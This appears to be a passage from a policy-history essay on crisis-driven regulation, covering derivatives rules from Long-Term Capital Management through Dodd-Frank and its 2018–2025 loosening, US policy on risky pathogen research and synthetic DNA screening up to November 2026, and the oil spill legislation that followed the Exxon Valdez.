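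The dispute was partly about jurisdiction. Born complained that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC wanted to divide her agency's powers among themselves. A bill then before the House would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury secretary's permission before proposing any rule on swaps, though Born had so far put forward only a list of questions.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of its investors' money, and its derivatives had a notional value of more than $1 trillion. It mostly bet that gaps between the prices of similar securities would narrow. When Russia defaulted in August, investors moved into the safest bonds, the gaps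 widened, and the fund lost most of its capital in weeks.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main lenders together, and in late September they put in $3.6 billion to take it over. In *Statement by William J. McDonough*, the bank's president, McDonough (1998), told a House committee that the bank had acted because a default would have led the fund's counterparties to close out their contracts and sell its collateral all at once, which he judged an unacceptable risk to the American economy. In testimony to the same committee, published by the CFTC (1998), Born said the episode should be a "wakeup call" about unknown risks in over-the-counter derivatives.

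Congress instead imposed a six-month moratorium on the CFTC in October 1998, after the rescue, according to *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. The Treasury was still arguing that freezing the agency's powers would make the system safer by removing doubt about the contracts.

The rescue was a weak focusing event for several reasons. The money was private, and the losers were rich investors and banks, so no group of victims could organise. The New York Fed had arranged the deal by the time most people heard of the problem, so the public heard official explanations along with the news. This did not meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. The stock market soon recovered, and the economy kept growing.

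The officials who had opposed Born also led the inquiry. Rubin chaired the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The group's *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) concluded that the main issue was how to limit excessive leverage, or investing with too much borrowed money. This was fair, because the fund would have survived with less debt, but derivatives were one of the ways it had taken on so much risk unseen. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* notes that the group saw market discipline as the best defence, which in practice meant more caution from the lenders that had just financed the fund.

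The group asked Congress for more power to get information from the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) explained that the SEC and CFTC could hardly detect a risk like this one without that power. Congress did not grant it.

### The 2000 Act

Born left office in 1999. That November the Working Group, with a new CFTC chairman, unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most over-the-counter derivatives from the commodities law. At a U.S. Senate hearing the next year, the chairman of the agriculture committee cited the near collapse of Long-Term Capital Management and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate these contracts on its own as reasons he and his House counterpart had asked for the study. The fund's failure had thus helped to put derivatives on the agenda, and the officials who took up the subject used the occasion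 to deregulate them.

Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The Act removed most derivatives between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority and left the SEC only limited powers against fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made credit default swaps illegal. It allowed clearinghouses for swaps but did not require anyone to use them.

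By June 2008 the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives had grown sevenfold, from $95 trillion to $673 trillion. Credit default swaps, a minor product in 2000, had reached tens of trillions of dollars.

### AIG and the 2010 Act

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of debt through its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. That debt included about $78 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages and other consumer loans. Because AIG had good credit, it had initially put up little or no margin. But many contracts required it to post collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG.

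House prices fell, and mortgage securities fell with them. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and rating agencies downgraded AIG the same day. AIG could not meet the new demands for collateral. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion in return for nearly 80 percent of the company, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Banks that had bought protection from AIG received full value on most of it. Without the rescue, they would have been in the same position as the five banks in the example.

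Derivatives were one of several causes of the crisis. Mortgage companies had lent recklessly, banks relied on short-term borrowing, and AIG lost billions by lending out securities that belonged to its insurance businesses. Regulating swaps would not have stopped the fall in house prices, though margin rules could have stopped AIG from making such large promises. The report of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, cited in Born (2011), called the 2000 Act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Born served on the commission, and its Republican members dissented. In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he had been partly wrong to oppose regulation of credit default swaps.

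In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in Pittsburgh that all standardised over-the-counter derivatives should go through clearinghouses by the end of 2012, and trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. Firms would have to report every contract to a central database, and contracts outside clearinghouses would face higher capital requirements. The commitment weakened the old argument that American rules would drive business to London.

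President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Title VII divides authority over swaps between the CFTC and the SEC and has four main requirements.

- **Clearing.** Swaps that regulators designate must go through a clearinghouse, and usually trade on an exchange or a similar platform.
- **Reporting.** Firms must report all swaps to a data repository, so that regulators can see who owes what to whom.
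- **Margin and capital.** Dealers must collect margin on swaps that do not go through a clearinghouse and hold capital against them.
- **Registration.** Dealers and other very large participants must register and meet standards of conduct.

Born asked about nearly all of this in 1998. Clearing would have dealt directly with the failures in the example, because the bank's counterparty would have been the clearinghouse and the insurer would have paid margin every day. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, which the CFTC acknowledged in 1998 when it asked how to supervise one.

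### Warren's prepared proposal

The Act also contained a measure that is easier to trace to one person. In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission. In *Unsafe at Any Rate*, she argued that nobody could sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell a refinancing with the same chance of putting a family on the street.

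She blamed the way regulation was organised. Bank regulators existed mainly to keep banks sound, and they supervised lenders by type of company rather than type of loan. In 2005, 52 percent of subprime mortgages, the costly loans made to riskier borrowers, came from companies with no federal supervision. A bank that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its charter. She proposed a single agency for all consumer credit, modelled on the one that checks the safety of household goods.

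By 2009, both houses of Congress had bills to create a Financial Product Safety Commission and the Obama administration had proposed its own version, according to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009). The result was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot withhold funding in the yearly budget. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the University of Sheffield, attributes the Dodd-Frank Act's passage partly to divisions within the finance industry, which made the opposition ineffective. Small banks, for instance, kept their existing examiners.

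### Whether crisis laws should expire

Warren's article had a great advantage in 2009 because it was already written, but Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, considers reliance on ready-made proposals a defect of crisis legislation. Her *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that legislators in a financial crisis must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt whatever proposals activists have ready. Her prime example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals. Congress copied its costly audits of internal controls from a 1991 banking law without studying whether they suited other companies. Dodd-Frank runs to 848 pages and called for some 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. As a side effect, its clearing requirement raised risks for some pension funds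 because of how clearinghouses handled their collateral.

*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that financial laws passed in response to crises are very hard to repeal because a minority can block change at so many points in American government. It therefore proposes that each law expire after five or six years unless Congress renews it. An independent panel would first judge the law against criteria written into it, and Congress would vote on the panel's recommendation even if its committees did nothing.

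John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the greater danger is that reform will not happen or will not last. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from Mancur Olson's theory that small, organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Investors are scattered, and many people like easy credit, so preventing financial collapses is a "political orphan". A crisis briefly gives politicians a reason to organise the majority. When public anger fades, regulators soften the rules, enforcement weakens and legislators trim the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the regulatory sine curve.

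The best evidence in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) concerns bankers' pay. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged reckless risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016, but had adopted none by the time the paper was published. The paper also describes banks moving swaps to foreign subsidiaries to escape CFTC oversight.

Romano finds a contradiction in Coffee's argument that industry captures the agencies that carry out a law, since he also relies on those agencies to fix the law's mistakes. She prefers a public review in Congress, where unions, pension funds and trial lawyers can oppose the banks. But the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because an industry lobbies against any rule that costs it money, and that pressure can remove foolish rules as well as useful ones.

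Romano gives too little weight to one drawback of expiry dates. A law can lapse without review if Congress fails to vote, as the chemical-plant security programme did in 2023. An expiry date can also help reformers, as the Superfund tax's did, so much depends on who has the votes when it arrives.

The history of derivatives also complicates the claim that laws written in calm periods are better. The 2000 Act followed a year of study by expert agencies, without public panic, and it turned out worse than the hurried law that replaced it. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that financial laws mostly come from crises, and emphasizes the role of individual policy entrepreneurs and their temporary coalitions.

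### The loosening of 2018 and what followed

Dodd-Frank had put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. Coffee agreed that the old threshold had been too low but thought the new one might be too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest subprime lender before the crisis, had assets between the two thresholds.

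So did Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had invested its customers' deposits heavily in long-term bonds, whose prices fell as interest rates rose, and it had dropped much of its protection against rising rates, including swaps like the one in Born's example. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, and the government then guaranteed all its deposits.

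In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors, who had found serious weaknesses and acted slowly. It concluded that the looser rules after 2018 had contributed to the failure. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been short of easily saleable assets by December 2022. The official stress tests might not have caught the problem, because their scenarios assumed falling interest rates. The failure supports Coffee's view of the 2018 change, but does not show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

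Congress passed no new law afterward. As in 1998, a quick rescue left few victims. Regulators proposed a large increase in capital requirements in July 2023. The banks campaigned against it, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve offered an increase about half as large. Neither version had taken effect when President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The new administration went further than the 2018 Act. In February 2025 the consumer bureau's acting director ordered its staff to stop nearly all work. He later tried to dismiss most of them, and their union fought the dismissals in court. In July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. In November bank regulators lowered a leverage requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026.

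Coffee predicted the direction of these changes, but they followed elections more closely than any gradual loss of public interest. Romano had warned that a change of government could transform how officials applied Dodd-Frank because, unlike most earlier crisis laws, it had passed largely on party lines. Her claim that crisis laws are nearly permanent has held up less well. Congress amended Dodd-Frank within eight years, and officials weakened other parts of it without amending it.

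Title VII has lasted better than either the bureau or the bank thresholds. Clearinghouses now handle about three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives by notional amount and well over half of credit default swaps. The clearinghouses earn fees from this business, and the big dealers have paid for the systems that connect to them. Congress also exempted ordinary companies that use swaps to protect their own business, such as airlines hedging the price of fuel, so the rules met little opposition outside finance.

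## Dangerous pathogen research and gene synthesis

Since 2010, the US government has issued five policies on research with dangerous pathogens, in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026. Most of them followed an alarming event, and none was an act of Congress. By contrast, Congress made the clearing of swaps a legal requirement in 2010, and that rule has changed little since.

The first of two problems governments face in this field is research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between people. Scientists deliberately do a small amount of this work to learn which natural strains to watch and how to design vaccines against them. Critics say the knowledge rarely justifies the risk that a laboratory worker is infected, a sample is stolen or someone misuses a published method. Officials call research "dual-use" when its findings could help or harm, and "gain-of-function"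 when it gives a pathogen a new ability. The second term is so broad that people on opposite sides of the debate often use it for different experiments.

The other problem is the sale of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order genes online, and companies make them to specification and ship them. Many companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and checking who the customer is, but no federal law requires this.

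### The anthrax letters and the 2002 Act

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The government had no full record of which laboratories held anthrax. After an Ohio white supremacist bought plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, Congress had told the health department in 1996 to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. But a laboratory that already had a listed pathogen did not have to report it.

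The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 closed that gap. Laboratories that held a select agent had to register, secure the agent and submit their staff to FBI checks. The final bill passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. Bill Frist, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, led the work in the Senate, where they had sponsored a 2000 law on preparing for biological attacks. The letters met all of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, and the Act mostly enlarged an existing programme.

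The Act controlled who could hold a listed pathogen, but not what they did with it. It was also a weaker safeguard against a similar attack than it seemed at the time. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist whose job was to work with anthrax. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

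In 2004 another expert panel proposed that the government set up a national advisory board and review seven kinds of experiment before they went ahead. The Bush administration created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year but gave it no power to stop research. The government did not introduce the review until a later event prompted it.

### The ferret studies of 2011

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

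The advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods, a request it had never made before. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work, and they later extended the pause to about a year. The board changed its mind in March after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full.

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in the same month. It could act within about three months because most of the text already existed. The policy's seven categories of worrying experiments resembled those of the 2004 panel, and the board had proposed a review system in 2007. Agencies now had to check any research they funded that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and fell into one of the seven categories. A second policy in 2014 added reviews by universities.

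Neither policy covered institutions that received no federal money for the life sciences, and the list included no coronavirus. Both also relied on the funding agencies, which had approved the ferret studies. This arrangement fits what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy subsystem, since NIH paid for the research, employed some of the scientists and provided the advisory board's staff. The controversy frightened specialists and received heavy newspaper coverage for a few months, but it harmed nobody, and mostly the same people kept making the decisions.

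### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out live anthrax bacteria that its staff believed were dead, possibly exposing about 75 workers. In July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC then admitted that a flu laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory, and that senior officials had not heard of it for weeks. Nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

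None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they happened at some of the best laboratories in the country, and defenders of that research had relied on the safety of such laboratories. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks and benefits. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half.

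Lipsitch's group had a demand ready but no rule to propose. The administration commissioned a long risk assessment, the advisory board reported in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017, days before President Obama left office. That December, the health department turned the guidance into a review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause had an advantage over an ordinary deadline because researchers could not get their money until officials settled on a rule, and so had a reason to keep asking for one.

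The resulting policy was modest. A committee inside the health department would review proposals likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, but only if the funding agency referred them. The policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and other departments did not adopt it. The health department did not publish the committee's reasoning. When COVID-19 appeared two years later, the committee had reviewed only a handful of projects.

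### COVID-19 and its disputed origin

COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. It dominated the agenda, as DeLeo and colleagues found, but people disagreed about what had caused it, so it did not give policy on pathogen research a clear direction.

If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the pandemic is a very strong argument for restricting research. If it came from animals sold at a market there, the obvious remedies are controls on the wildlife trade and more surveillance, including some of the research that critics want to stop. Congress lost interest before anyone had established the cause. Many virologists favour the market explanation. US intelligence agencies are split, mostly with low confidence in either answer, and China has withheld early data that might help.

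The dispute soon became partisan. At Senate hearings in 2021, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan through a grant to an American organisation. Fauci denied that the work was gain-of-function research. They were using different definitions of the term, so each could find support for his position. Epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists of no particular party had supported stricter oversight, but now anyone who did so seemed to be taking sides over Fauci.

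A December 2022 spending law required the White House to review its policies on risky pathogen research at regular intervals. The advisory board recommended wider oversight in early 2023, and in May 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier policies into one. The new policy covered many more pathogens and required researchers to consider what an experiment was likely to produce, as well as whether the pathogen was on a list. It still did not apply to institutions without federal money. Those it covered had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025.

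On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to replace the 2024 policy and, in the meantime, to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Like the EPA's 2017 chemical accident rule, the 2024 policy allowed a long time for preparation, so no one had much to lose when a new administration discarded it.

### The deadlines of the 2025 order

The order allowed 90 days for a new framework on DNA screening, 120 days for a new research policy and 180 days for a strategy on privately funded research. The administration missed all three deadlines. The research policy, due in early September 2025, came out on 28 July 2026. The screening policy followed on 5 November, 15 months late according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think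 tank. There is still no strategy for privately funded research. According to the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working group will explore the options, and stopping such research would require a new statute.

In the meantime, the suspension served as the policy. In June 2025 NIH defined the banned category as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) relayed this definition to the university's scientists. The definition was broad and did not mention pandemics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.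 The projects will stay suspended until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews.

The July 2026 policy replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Research that might have one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a single new review body. Scientists must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

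In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Critics had demanded independent review for years, and Paul included it in a 2024 Senate bill. The policy only partly meets this demand, because the funding agencies set up the review body and can reject its advice.

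Scientists on both sides of the old argument have criticized it. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules since 2014, thought it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban.

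The text supports Lipsitch's view. Its opening section rules out the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition allows the benefits for vaccines and treatments to be weighed against the risks. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the guidance is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. A ban with unclear limits may deter careful scientists more than careless ones, because careful scientists will not sign a statement they are unsure of.

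### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Internationally, COVID-19 led to a treaty that deals mainly with pandemic preparation and response and avoids the question of the virus's origin. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The United States had announced in January that it was leaving WHO and took no part.

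The negotiators could not settle how countries would share pathogens. A country that found a new virus would hand over samples and genetic data quickly. In a pandemic, drug companies that used them would set aside a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO and donate at least half of that share. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they promise samples, and countries with large drug industries are wary of binding their companies. The negotiators moved the terms to an annex, and governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

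### Voluntary DNA screening

The history of DNA screening has been quieter, with no deaths or mass exposure. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from purchased DNA. One of them told the *New York Times* that he meant it as a warning. The subject came closest to a focusing event with a June 2006 story in *The Guardian*, for which a reporter used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

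Companies reacted first. Within weeks, seven of them formed a consortium to agree on common practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted sound regulation in place before anything went wrong, partly because they had already seen a badly worded law. A 2004 law against making smallpox defined the virus so loosely that the definition arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine, so a company could have committed a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The first consortium relied on volunteers and faded, but in 2009 five companies founded the more durable International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

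In December 2006 the advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, on the grounds that officials could revise it easily and would not need a regulator to enforce it. The guidance, published in October 2010, left out short strands of DNA, which are harder to screen, and dangerous sequences from pathogens that the law did not already control. Some in the industry thought it was weaker than the screening they already did.

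Officials had promised to review the guidance regularly. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers complied and that a condition on federal grants would give all of them a strong reason to comply. The White House began a review in 2018, after Canadian scientists published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, but the review lapsed. The health department started again in August 2020, during the pandemic, with a public request for comments, which drew 15 responses, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. Very few people were engaged with the subject, and COVID-19 had not changed that. The revised guidance of October 2023 was broader but remained voluntary.

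### From AI policy to a binding condition

Concern about AI led the government to make screening a condition of federal research funding, more than 17 years after the advisory board had proposed it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 responded to fears that AI systems would help people design or make biological weapons, and it called for a framework for screening DNA orders. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told agencies to require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that screened orders.

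The connection with AI also put the framework's standing in doubt when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The purchasing rule was to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, the order on pathogen research required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

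The idea survived because both administrations wanted it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work for fear of AI-assisted attacks, after cutting the offices that had done it.

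Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, explain the revival with Kingdon's three streams. Past experiments, the pandemic and AI made the problem visible, the industry's protocols had matured into a workable proposal, and national security gave both parties a reason to agree. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. The later count includes letters, strategy papers and bills that never passed, so it measures attention better than results. Their account also gives COVID-19 more weight than the sequence of events supports. The pandemic made people care about biological threats in general, but an order on AI imposed the screening condition.

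AI developers have since joined the coalition openly. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for all suppliers. Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, and its signatories included the chief executives of major AI companies, AI sceptics, safety organisations and life scientists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy campaign group, had already sent the White House its own proposals in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). AI evaluators have mainly contributed evidence. The letter cites tests in which AI systems outperformed PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, though the signatories concede that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed".

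The allies support screening for different reasons. Suppliers that already screen lose business to rivals that save money by not doing so, much as American CFC producers lost business to European ones after the aerosol ban. AI developers have no duties under screening, since somebody else operates it, and it may weaken the case for rules on their models. It can still be a good measure, because a DNA order is a point at which a plan has to become a physical object, whichever AI system helped with it. However, Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones and could shape the rules to suit themselves.

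### The November 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

The policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether the screening works, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screening system has not approved.

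NIH has set the compliance dates for its own grants at 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin for the school's researchers. Its existing requirements under the 2024 framework apply until then.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects reactions from the journal *Science*, most of them favourable to the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague. Gronvall, who in 2010 had praised the voluntary guidance and advised against anything stricter, now considered screening necessary but only one measure among several. She noted that the rule does not cover the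 many benchtop machines already in use.

The largest omission is private buyers. A company or individual without federal money can still order from a supplier that does not screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a rule for the whole American market would also reach many foreign suppliers. The European Commission proposed such a rule for all sellers in the European Union in December 2025, and adoption is expected in 2027. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

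Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would require every supplier with American customers to screen, backed by audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced bills, and the signatories of the June letter urged states to follow existing federal and industry guidelines so that suppliers do not face conflicting laws.

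Both federal bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Until Congress passes a law, the screening requirement rests on an executive policy that a later president can replace, as Trump replaced Biden's.

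## Two oil spills and a train derailment

Advocates of stricter rules on pathogen research could point to few proven victims, and the pandemic's origin remained unsettled. By contrast, three American transport and energy accidents each had a known cause, visible damage and a clearly responsible company. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Congress rewrote the law on oil spills in less than 17 months. In April 2010 a blowout under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released about twelve times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico, but no comparable safety law followed. In February 2023 a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The derailment killed nobody, and the bill it prompted is still before Congress.

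### Fourteen years of oil spill bills

A House committee held the first hearings on a comprehensive oil spill law in 1975. The House passed a bill in five of the next six Congresses, and the Senate passed its own version twice, but the two never agreed on a text. Hardly anyone opposed a federal law in itself, and the main obstacle was disagreement over whether it should override the states' own rules.

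Maine had adopted a law in 1970 that let the state recover the full cost of a spill, and 18 other states had copied it. Oil and shipping companies wanted a single federal limit instead, much as chemical manufacturers later wanted one federal rule for their products. They also wanted the United States to join an international agreement that capped what a tanker owner would pay, and the George H. W. Bush administration supported them. George Mitchell, a Democratic senator from Maine, opposed them for eight years, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Mitchell’s spill bill passes Senate*.

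Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the latest House bill eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989, according to a NOAA chronology. Mitchell, who had become Senate majority leader that January, introduced a Senate bill on 4 April.

The spill weakened the case for a cap on liability, because Exxon's cleanup cost about $2 billion, far more than the international agreement would have made a tanker owner pay. In November 1989 the House voted to let states keep stricter laws. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* describes the day's debate as mostly about that question. Supporters of preemption had argued that a single standard would speed up the response to the next spill.

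Even then the bill nearly stalled. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported in June that the committee reconciling the House and Senate versions had made little progress in seven months, and suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might speed up the talks. The negotiators agreed on 26 July. The House approved the agreed bill 360 to 0, and Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

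The Act settled four matters.

- **State law.** States may impose liability beyond the federal limits. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that this freedom does not extend to the design and operation of tankers, which remain a federal subject.
- **Liability.** The owner or operator pays for the cleanup and for damage to property, livelihoods and natural resources, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The limit does not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.
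- **Trust fund.** A tax on oil pays into a fund that can spend up to $1 billion on a spill when the owner does not pay. Congress had created the fund in 1986 but had never authorised anyone to use it.
- **Double hulls.** New tankers need a second hull inside the first, so that a grounding is less likely to open the cargo tanks. Single-hulled ships had to leave American trade in stages by 2015.

The double-hull rule has lasted. In 1992 governments adopted a similar requirement for tankers worldwide, and owners who had bought the more expensive ships had no reason to support letting cheaper ones back in. The tax, however, lapsed from 1995 to 2006.

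### Why a reactor accident had less effect

Birkland's research helps explain why Congress responds more to some accidents than others. He examined testimony at congressional hearings on oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes, and coded each witness by affiliation and tone, according to a student's summary on MIT OpenCourseWare. He found that the main subjects on the agenda changed after most events. Damage and news coverage usually increased attention, but the politics of each field substantially affected what came next, according to *Thomas A. Birkland* (Scholars Strategy Network).

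The difference also appears between earthquakes and hurricanes, where there is no company to blame. Witnesses testifying about earthquakes mostly discussed how to reduce future damage, while those testifying about hurricanes mostly discussed relief money. Birkland attributes this to the earthquake field's larger and more cohesive coalition, which had proposals for prevention.

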